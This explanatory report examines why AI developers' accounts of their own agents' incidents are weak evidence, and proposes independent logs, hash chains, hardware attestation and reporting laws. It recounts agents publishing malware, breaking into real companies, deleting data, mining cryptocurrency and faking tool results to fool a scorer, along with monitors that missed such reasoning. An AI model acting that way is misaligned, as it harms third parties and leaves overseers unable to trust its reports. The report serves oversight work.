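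Cloud companies also invest in model developers, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI. If an agent running on Anthropic's Claude created unauthorized servers in a customer's AWS account, Amazon would hold the log, and the value of its investment would depend partly on Claude's reputation. This conflict is probably milder than when the developer runs the infrastructure itself, because the affected customer also pays Amazon. None of the incidents from 2025 and 2026 described so far tests this.

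Finally, the host may be independent of the developer. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible, so a wish to protect OpenAI could not have influenced the disclosure. A host can be more independent of some developers than of others. GitHub is more independent of Anthropic than of OpenAI because it belongs to Microsoft. An independent host also has its own interests, such as not looking careless about security.

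| Arrangement | Example | Holder of the agent trace | Holder of the cloud or platform log | Main reason to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated provider | Amazon's engineers using Kiro on AWS | The provider | The provider | It sells both the agent and the cloud |
| Developer on a rented cloud | OpenAI's research environment | The developer | The cloud provider, for the developer | The developer's reputation; the cloud provider's duty to its customer |
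| Cloud company with a stake | An agent running on Claude in a customer's AWS account | Whoever runs the agent | The cloud company | The value of its investment |
| Independent host | Hugging Face in July 2026 | The developer | The host | Its own security failings |

### The argument and its premises

The case for discounting a company's word rests on three premises:

1. The company that operates a system decides what the system records, how long it keeps the records, and who may see them.
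2. The company can lose by finding that its own model acted without authority.
3. Outsiders often can't reconstruct events without the company's records.

If all three premises hold, the company's silence or its account of a cause is weaker evidence than it would be from someone with the same records and nothing to lose. This is not a reason to believe the opposite of what the company says. Each premise also faces an objection that is correct in some cases.

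### Who decides what a log contains

Customers can export their logs, which makes them much less dependent on the provider for records. A company that copies its CloudTrail entries into its own storage doesn't have to ask AWS for them after an incident, and AWS can't withdraw them. This is usually enough when an agent creates a server or access key.

However, customers can export only what the provider records and makes available to them. The best-documented example involved human hackers rather than AI agents. In May and June 2023, a group linked to China read the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The US State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts. The department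 had written its own alert to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Few of the other victims, if any, had bought it.

After the discovery, Microsoft turned on the premium log for victims who lacked it, but it couldn't give them entries for earlier events because it hadn't collected them. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that the practice of charging extra for security logs should stop.

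Microsoft has since changed this. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced that Microsoft would turn on the new logs automatically for federal agencies and keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90. According to a Microsoft notice, the company was due to give customers with the standard service the same kinds of events, including MailItemsAccessed, by mid-September 2024. The following January, CISA (2025) published a guide to using the logs.

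Microsoft still charges differently for logs depending on who made the AI. It includes activity logs for Copilot, its own AI assistant, in the standard service, but bills by usage for logs of other companies' AI applications. The reason may be innocent, since collecting records from outside software costs money. But a customer trying to save money will have better records of Microsoft's assistant than of its competitors'.

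Exporting a log also doesn't help if the entries are wrong. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Copilot could summarize a file without the audit log recording that it had used the file. Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that this could happen by accident, and that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it by mid-August. An independent test in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) confirmed that the entries now included the files.

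Microsoft told Korman on August 14 that it had no plans to inform customers, because they didn't have to install anything and its policy was to issue public notices only for cloud flaws that it rated critical. That policy was general, so Microsoft may not have been protecting Copilot in particular. But a hospital that relied on the log to prove who had opened patients' files still needed to know that entries from before the fix could be incomplete. Microsoft made the assistant, stored the files, wrote the log and decided whether to announce the gap, and a customer's own copy of the log would have had the same gap. Pistachio sells products that watch for risky behavior by employees, so it benefits when companies worry about their logs, but Microsoft's fix and the independent test support its account of the flaw.

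### What a company can lose, and what it can gain

GeekWire points out that Amazon both uses coding agents and sells them to AWS customers, so stories about outages caused by AI are especially unwelcome to the company. A developer that reports an incident may also have to compensate victims, answer to regulators or delay a release.

On the other side, concealment is expensive if it fails. Let *D* be the cost of disclosing an incident now, *L* the cost if it comes out later, and *q* the chance that it will. A company that cared only about cost would disclose if

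*D* < *qL*

If disclosure costs $2 million and later exposure costs $10 million, the company should disclose whenever the chance of exposure is above 20%. Liability and reputation can therefore give a company a reason to disclose even if it considers only its finances.

However, *q* depends on the third premise. Exposure is likely when a victim has good records, so the company is better off disclosing. If only the company has records, exposure usually requires a leak, so the company has the least incentive to disclose when outsiders most need it to.

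Companies don't always behave as this calculation predicts. After Alibaba's own firewall flagged ROME, its researchers published what they found. No reports suggest that anyone outside Alibaba had noticed, so the company could probably have kept quiet. In a paper meant to present the new model, the researchers wrote that current models remain "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability".

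Running its own infrastructure also helped Alibaba find the cause, because it held both the firewall records and the training traces. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the corresponding records were split between two companies.

The disclosure partly served Alibaba's interest, because *Let It Flow* also describes safety data and a testing system that the team built in response, and the incident helps promote that work. Still, a company determined to protect ROME's image would have left out the cryptocurrency mining. The case shows that an integrated provider can investigate and report its own model's misconduct, but not how often providers do so, because any cases they successfully hid would be unavailable for comparison.

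### What outsiders can work out for themselves

Victims often have their own records. The State Department detected the 2023 intrusion through its own alert, and Hugging Face reconstructed much of the 2026 one from its platform logs. Outsiders can also test publicly sold products, which is how Unit 42 discovered how broad Google's default permissions for agents were. So the third premise is false for some incidents and only partly true for others.

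In the Microsoft case, victims couldn't fully check the company's account against their own records. Microsoft first told the US Commerce Department that the hackers had entered the department's email on June 21, 2023, but later supplied logs that put the date at June 6. Some of Microsoft's information came from logs that only its internal teams could see. Commerce asked for those logs, received part of what it wanted, and couldn't complete its own assessment. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity, because the British victims also lacked the premium log.

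Outsiders depended even more on Microsoft to learn the cause. The hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof of identity. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a snapshot that a computer saves when a program fails. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realized it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but didn't correct the public post until March 12, 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the leak could not judge whether it was still open.

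In September, Microsoft stated a plausible theory too confidently, but it need not have lied. The conflict of interest is easier to see in the following six months, when correcting the statement would have been embarrassing and no customer had the records to demand a correction. Microsoft also lacked the logs to determine how the hackers had stolen the key, so sometimes even the company that runs the system can't reconstruct what happened.

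### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. It started on July 23 by reviewing records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs. The earliest incident dated from April.

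The tests took place in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the access was open. In all three incidents, Claude got into the systems of a real organization:

- Claude Mythos 5 created an email account and an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used them to publish a malicious package. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure.
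- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The accounts and the package were clearly created without authorization. Like the AISI agents' objects on GitHub, they were created where the operator's own audit logs could not record them. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but the explanation for it was in Anthropic's transcripts, and to PyPI the package would have looked like any other malware from a new user.

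Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. This supports the third premise more strongly than the Microsoft case does, because these victims had no suspicion to investigate and might never have learned of the intrusions if Anthropic had not looked. Anthropic's conduct also counts against a cynical reading of the second premise, because the company searched for incidents that nobody had accused it of, stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day, and published the results within a week. However, a competitor's disclosure had just made such news less damaging and may have made silence look riskier.

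The first account was incomplete. While assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group that is to investigate the incidents, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

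Anthropic also revised its explanation:

| Subject | First account, July 30 | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Three incidents in six runs | Four incidents in seven runs |
| Cause | Closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment | Open internet access, together with biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| Mythos 5 | It believed that it was in a simulation | It went on attacking when researchers made the signs of reality clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
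| Opus 4.7 | It extracted credentials and reached production data | It also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| The research model's decision to stop | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, since it continued in most reruns |

All of these changes made the incidents look worse for Anthropic. A conflict of interest would produce that pattern, because the company would be less critical of an early explanation that favored it. Anthropic instead says that it wanted to publish quickly and relied too much on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Both explanations could be partly right, and the published evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Anthropic did correct its own account in detail within months, even though the corrections were to its disadvantage.

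Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts also has a weakness. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The large search did find that incident, so it evidently got around this problem, but it could have missed a similar case that nobody knew about.

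### What silence is worth

Suppose that a developer has reported no unauthorized acts by its agents this year. How much should that reassure an outsider? Let *d* be the chance that the company detects an incident if one happens, and *r* the chance that it discloses an incident it has detected. Assume that the company never reports an incident that didn't happen. If nothing happened, it is then certain to be silent. If an incident did happen, it is silent unless it both detects and discloses the incident, so the chance of silence is 1 − *dr*. Dividing the first chance by the second gives

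Ratio = 1 / (1 − *dr*)

If the company detects 80% of incidents and discloses every one it detects, it is silent after 20% of incidents, so silence is 5 times as likely when there was no incident as when there was one. If it discloses only half of the incidents it detects, it is silent after 60% of incidents, and the ratio falls to about 1.7.

The ratio shows how far silence should change somebody's mind, but the resulting belief depends on what they thought before. The last column below is for an outsider who initially put the chance of an incident at 10%:

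| Detection | Disclosure of detected cases | Silence after an incident | Ratio | Chance of an incident, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 5 | 2.2% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 1.7 | 6.3% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% | 1.7 | 6.3% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 8.2% |
| 0% | Any | 100% | 1 | 10% |

The second and third rows give the same result because only the product *dr* matters. An outsider who hears nothing can't distinguish a company that discloses half of the incidents it finds from one that finds half as many and discloses them all. Honesty alone doesn't make silence informative. Before July 23, Anthropic had detected none of the four incidents later found in its tests, so its silence was no evidence that they hadn't happened, however willing it was to disclose them.

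Detection also takes time, so a lack of reported incidents is more reassuring a year after a test than a week after, provided that somebody has kept looking. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known. The implied detection rate of 75% is uncertain because it is based on only four incidents and excludes any that both searches missed.

The calculation also treats all incidents alike. A company may be less willing to disclose the most embarrassing ones, in which case its silence is least informative about them. Laws that require companies to report serious breaches have the opposite effect by raising *r* for the worst cases.

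Under this formula, the integrated arrangement isn't always the worst for outsiders, because separating the developer from the infrastructure can make silence less informative if it makes incidents harder to find. For example, if an integrated provider detects 90% of incidents because it holds all the records, but discloses only 60% of those, the ratio for its silence is about 2.2. If a developer and a separate host together detect only 50% of incidents but disclose 90% of those, the ratio is about 1.8. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones for any provider.

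### Kiro and the two explanations of an outage

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro had caused an outage at AWS the previous December. Amazon operated the agent, sold it and owned the cloud, so the case tests all three premises.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's report, in which four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them and gave the tools the same permissions as those people. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

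Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The disruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. It was limited to one of 39 geographic Regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

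Amazon employees also told the newspaper that another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was therefore denying only that the second outage had affected AWS, although a reader could easily have thought it was denying that there had been one.

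#### How both explanations can be true

"Misconfigured access" explains why AWS allowed the deletion. "The agent chose it" explains why anything requested the deletion in the first place. If the newspaper's account is right, the outage needed both:

| | Agent plans a small repair | Agent plans to delete and recreate the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Role too narrow to delete the environment | No outage | AWS refuses the deletion |
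| Role broad enough to delete it | No outage | Outage |

Only the bottom right cell, which combines the broad role with the agent's choice, leads to an outage. Narrowing the role (the cell above) or changing the agent's choice (the cell to the left) would have prevented it, so there are grounds for blaming either one. The word "not" in Amazon's statement goes too far, because showing that the role was too broad doesn't show that the agent's choice played no part.

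Amazon's comparison with other tools has the same weakness. An engineer with that role could also have deleted the environment by hand, but the comparison doesn't establish how often an engineer would do so when asked to fix the same fault. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check this, an outsider would need the number of changes made by agents and by people, and the number of failures among each. Amazon hasn't published those figures.

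The available accounts also don't establish whether Kiro exceeded its authority. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization before it acts unless the user changes that setting. If the engineer saw the plan to delete the environment and approved it, the engineer made the mistake and the agent acted within its task. If the engineer had turned off the authorization requests and only told Kiro to fix a fault, deleting the environment may well have been overreach, and so may creating any replacement resources. Amazon holds the agent trace, which would show which of these happened, and the audit log, which would show which role Kiro used and what it deleted.

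The peer-review rule doesn't settle the dispute either, because a second reviewer is a sensible remedy for both a careless engineer and a reckless agent. The Decoder, though, finds the new safeguards hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that this was simply user error.

Amazon's explanation is still evidence. Its investigators presumably read the trace and the log, and a false statement about the role would have been risky when several employees were already talking to reporters. The claim that the role was misconfigured is credible, especially since the newspaper's account of the permissions supports it. The claim that AI was not a cause deserves less weight. Suppose a company in Amazon's position would give this explanation every time the role was the whole cause, and half the time when the agent's choice had contributed. The explanation would then be only twice as likely in the first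 case as in the second, which is too small a difference to convince anyone who started with real doubts.

The *Financial Times* report isn't neutral proof, because its anonymous sources may have had grievances and an AI tool that deletes its own company's system makes a better story than a badly configured role. But without those sources, the public might never have heard of the outage, because no customer had complained and Amazon's postmortem was internal.

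#### A deleted reference to AI

A month later, reporters obtained an internal document about different outages, on Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The document, prepared for a March 10 meeting about the incidents, initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The *Financial Times*, which saw both versions, reported that someone deleted that reference before the meeting. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) notes that CNBC also saw internal documents with the original wording and reported the deletion.

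Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", saying that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. As with Kiro, the bad advice helps explain why the outage started, even though a failed safeguard explains its size. Amazon also said that AWS was not involved and that the newspaper had corrected some of its early claims.

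Whoever deleted the phrase may have been correcting an early draft that blamed AI for too much. Amazon's later count of one incident would fit this explanation, although the draft covered several months and the count covered only recent outages. Somebody may also have removed an accurate statement because it would look bad if it leaked. The deletion is equally consistent with both explanations, so it is weak evidence that Amazon concealed anything. An outsider would need the incident reports on which the draft was based to choose between them, and Amazon holds those too.

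## Checks that do not depend on the developer's word

A company's account of its own agent is weak evidence because the company controls the records, could be harmed by what they reveal, and may be the only one that has them. Technical checks mostly reduce that control, while outside investigators and reporting laws mostly help others learn what the records contain. None of these measures removes the company's stake in what the records show, although penalties can make concealment more expensive.

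### Logs in someone else's hands

The simplest protection is to copy every log entry immediately to an account that the developer can add to but can't edit. An auditor could own that account. Neither an employee nor an agent with a stolen administrator credential could then rewrite the copy, and the developer would no longer decide how long the records last or whether the auditor sees them.

The developer would still decide what to log. It could also stop sending entries, so its software should send a short signal every minute even when nothing has happened. The auditor can then distinguish a period of no activity from a broken connection. If the developer runs its own cloud, the auditor's account should be with another cloud company, because otherwise the developer controls the disks that hold the auditor's copy of the log.

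Copying an agent's transcript immediately doesn't correct entries that were false from the start. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined from the Hugging Face intrusion. The researchers noticed only small, obvious tests but couldn't rule out subtler fakes. A cloud audit log is a useful cross-check because the cloud provider writes the entry when a request arrives, whatever the agent's transcript contains.

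### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry and *H* is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. A much weaker function, simple enough to work out by hand, can show the principle. It adds the number of letters in the entry to seven times the previous fingerprint and keeps the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is 0.

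| Entry | Original log | Fingerprint | Altered log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | create bucket | 12 | create bucket | 12 |
| 2 | create key | 9 + 7 × 12 = 93 | read file | 8 + 7 × 12 = 92 |
| 3 | delete bucket | 12 + 7 × 93 = 663, so 63 | delete bucket | 12 + 7 × 92 = 656, so 56 |

Suppose the developer changes "create key" to "read file" in the log to hide the new key. If it leaves the old fingerprints in place, anyone who recomputes them gets 92 where the log has 93. If it also recomputes that fingerprint and the later ones, the log is consistent again but ends in 56 instead of 63. Only someone who already had the original 63 can then detect the change.

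The chain therefore needs an outside witness, such as an auditor, who receives the latest fingerprint at regular intervals but doesn't need to see any entries. The witness would also notice if the developer deleted the third entry, because the log would then end in 93. But if the witness gets a fingerprint once an hour, the developer can rewrite anything it logged since the last one.

Suppose the agent also created a public endpoint, and the system never logged it. The fingerprints would still be 12, 93 and 63, and the witness would still confirm them. The chain reveals later changes to the log but not events missing from it. The Copilot audit entries that left out a file would have passed the same test.

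### Who writes the record

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, object that with ordinary audit logs, a party writes, stores and displays the record of its own behavior. They consider such logs good enough for debugging but not for a dispute, because a customer who asks whether the vendor's system blocked an action must rely on the vendor for the answer.

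In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, an agent must ask a mediator for permission before it acts. The mediator adds each decision to a signed hash chain. Customers can export the records and check them with a separate tool, without contacting the vendor's systems. If customers export the records regularly, the vendor has less control over them. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to the database and the signing key could rewrite and re-sign the history, and that only someone with an earlier export would have evidence of this. This is the same problem as the change from 63 to 56.

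An export can also be genuine but incomplete. Oswal and Cadeddu's software used to mistakenly return a reassuring result when it couldn't tell whether an export was complete, but it now returns "false". An agent that never contacts the mediator leaves no record in the chain. Finding such agents is the first of their five "primitives", or basic functions, but their scanner for unknown agents isn't in the running system yet.

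Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which built the system, and they report no measured outcomes. Their argument about who writes the record doesn't depend on the product, and it also applies to cloud audit logs. But AWS's log mostly records what customers do, so the objection is strongest when the agent is Amazon's own, as with Kiro.

### Omega and hardware attestation

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the cloud operator may be hostile. Its system, Omega, runs agents in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the cloud's software. The model runs on a graphics processor with similar protection.

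Omega divides the inside of the machine into three levels. A small monitor at the top checks that the system starts correctly. The middle level launches agents, compares their tool calls and messages with a written policy, and keeps a tamper-evident log. The agents and the model run at the bottom, where they can't reach the log. Each log record links an output to the agent's identity, its input, the context and the policy. The user who submitted the task receives the log with the result.

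The user can also request an attestation, a signed report that identifies the software and hardware in use. An integrated provider that hosted Omega couldn't quietly replace the logging software or edit the log. Its customers would have to trust the chipmakers, AMD and NVIDIA, instead of the provider.

The obvious way to get this protection is to give every agent its own confidential machine, but this is slow and uses a lot of computing resources. In tests by Bodea and colleagues, such a machine took about 18 seconds to start and performed 28% fewer random disk reads per second than an ordinary virtual machine. One server can hold only about 500 of them. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, the slowest 1% of scheduling delays exceeded 38 seconds, 22.5 times the figure for containers. Omega avoids most of this overhead by running many agents in one confidential machine. Its developers report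 that it matches the performance of unprotected systems and that messages between agents arrive more than ten times as fast as with separate machines.

Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks, denial of service, or side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. The exclusion of physical attacks matters most for an integrated provider, because it owns the building that houses the machines. The design also assumes that software behaves properly once the system has verified its identity. Verification would have confirmed that OpenAI's package server was genuine, but the server would still have contained the flaws that the agents exploited. OpenAI was also the user in its own evaluations, so it would have received the log itself.

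### What providers offer outsiders now

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and restricting AI models in use. The ratings rest on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS that Ansari saved in May 2026. Fifteen of the twenty have commercial technology behind them that a major provider already runs. But the rating doesn't mean that an outsider can rely on the result, and the mechanisms most useful for checking a provider are the least developed in this respect:

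| Mechanism | What providers offer | What an outsider lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Request tracing | All four can link requests to a customer's account | Records that don't come from the provider or its customer |
| Signed tool calls and agent traces | Two of the three providers that Ansari examined most closely | Signatures that a third party can verify |
| Hardware attestation | Google offers it for virtual machines, but none of the four offers it for calls to a model | Proof of which model produced an output |
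| Reports on capability tests | Two of the three | Independent confirmation of the results |

Model providers also keep their logs only briefly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of having their content stored. Google keeps such logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Like default audit logs, the provider's copy of a conversation could expire before anyone finds what the agent created.

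Ansari finds that the mechanisms work only if the company running the model cooperates, which is a serious limitation when that company is under suspicion. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, although a second person checked seven of them and agreed on five. The obstacle to hardware attestation is what providers choose to sell. Ansari thinks providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

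### The outside investigators of July 2026

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI (2026) said in late July that CrowdStrike was helping to check its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and how third parties were affected. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that its outside advisers helped identify improvements.

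OpenAI published its report on August 26, and METR and Redwood published theirs the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) mentions no separate report by CrowdStrike. An outsider who has only OpenAI's description of CrowdStrike's work also has to trust OpenAI about that work.

METR and Redwood sent three people, who took no payment. OpenAI planned for two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for a total of six. They received:

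- about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning
- about 1.2 million entries from the message board
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, which they estimate at $400,000

This was enough to establish things that Hugging Face couldn't have learned from its own logs, such as what the agents were trying to achieve and how they tampered with their transcripts. It made outsiders less dependent on OpenAI's interpretation, and the investigators reached a different view of the motive than OpenAI had.

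Wijk and colleagues also tested whether their transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Future investigators could use the same method, although here both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI.

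OpenAI kept control of the scope. It set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and repairs. The public load balancers date from July 19, after the period ended. The June 27 decision to let the evaluation continue was within the period, but the agreed questions did not cover it.

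OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators report that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One redaction they note concerns how the research model was trained and used.

Fortune (2026) asked why the investigators had only six days, why the scope was so narrow, and why they couldn't use the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use that model either. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, because three people can't read transcripts of millions of words each in six days. This was a weakness because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the intrusion, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. A longer visit or a model from another company would have helped.

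According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents in July. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

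An investigator with legal powers can examine a developer without being invited. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI intrusion. Unlike METR and Redwood, Bonta can demand documents and choose the questions. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for important records, with little success.

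### Duties to report

Laws in Europe and the United States now require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for these models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
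| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The law firm O'Melveny reports California's penalty for large developers. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, reports the New York deadlines and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

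#### Would a harmless bucket count?

Suppose that an agent creates an unauthorized storage bucket or user account, and the developer finds and removes it before it does any harm. The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
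- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

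The bucket doesn't fit any of the first three, because it harmed nobody. The fourth doesn't require harm, so it could cover an agent that created an administrator account and deceived its monitors to keep it, but not one that only created one extra bucket.

Mission Local reports that a California emergency official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that even the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood published their findings on faked tool results 16 days later, which make it at least arguable that the fourth definition applies. However, the agents meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, and someone would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

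Judging by the summary in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, New York's definition covers much the same events, so the developer would not have to report the harmless bucket there either.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Creating a harmless storage bucket doesn't meet this definition. The voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines by severity, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like such a breach. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public model, but the research model that carried out most of the intrusion was internal. Ansari cites research that finds the Act applies to AI used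 internally, with narrow exceptions, but considers the practical duties undeveloped.

#### What reporting changes

A duty to report makes staying silent more expensive, but the American penalties are small. In the earlier example, disclosing was cheaper if the chance of later exposure was above 20%. Adding California's maximum penalty for one violation to the cost of exposure lowers that threshold only to about 18%. The European maximum could have a much larger effect on a company with billions in revenue.

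The reporting duty also has no effect on incidents that the developer fails to detect, since California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The developer still controls the records. On the California form, it reports the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but it isn't asked for logs. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but a regulator without the logs would struggle to spot a false statement.

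California also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face doesn't have to wait for the developer to do so. The state must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a first step that relies on companies to disclose evidence and on the government to check it. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself has asked the state to strengthen the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the existing version.

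#### The federal bills

Congress has passed no comparable law. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their models. This could help stop an agent, but it wouldn't help anyone check the developer's account afterwards.

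Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three broader proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would set up a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. This would weaken a company's control of its records more than any other proposal, because the evaluators could see the records before anyone had chosen what to release. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

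### Cloud companies as reporters

Someone other than the developer could have the duty to report. Ansari discusses a proposal by Heim and colleagues that cloud companies act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for the AI developers that rent their machines. Banks have a similar role in detecting money laundering. Current American state laws don't give cloud companies this role. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers, whereas California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have bound cloud companies.

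Requiring cloud companies to report works best when the developer rents its cloud. The cloud company already has the audit log, so the requirement would give outsiders a source other than the developer and override the confidentiality that normally prevents disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI's cloud provider would have had records of the new load balancers.

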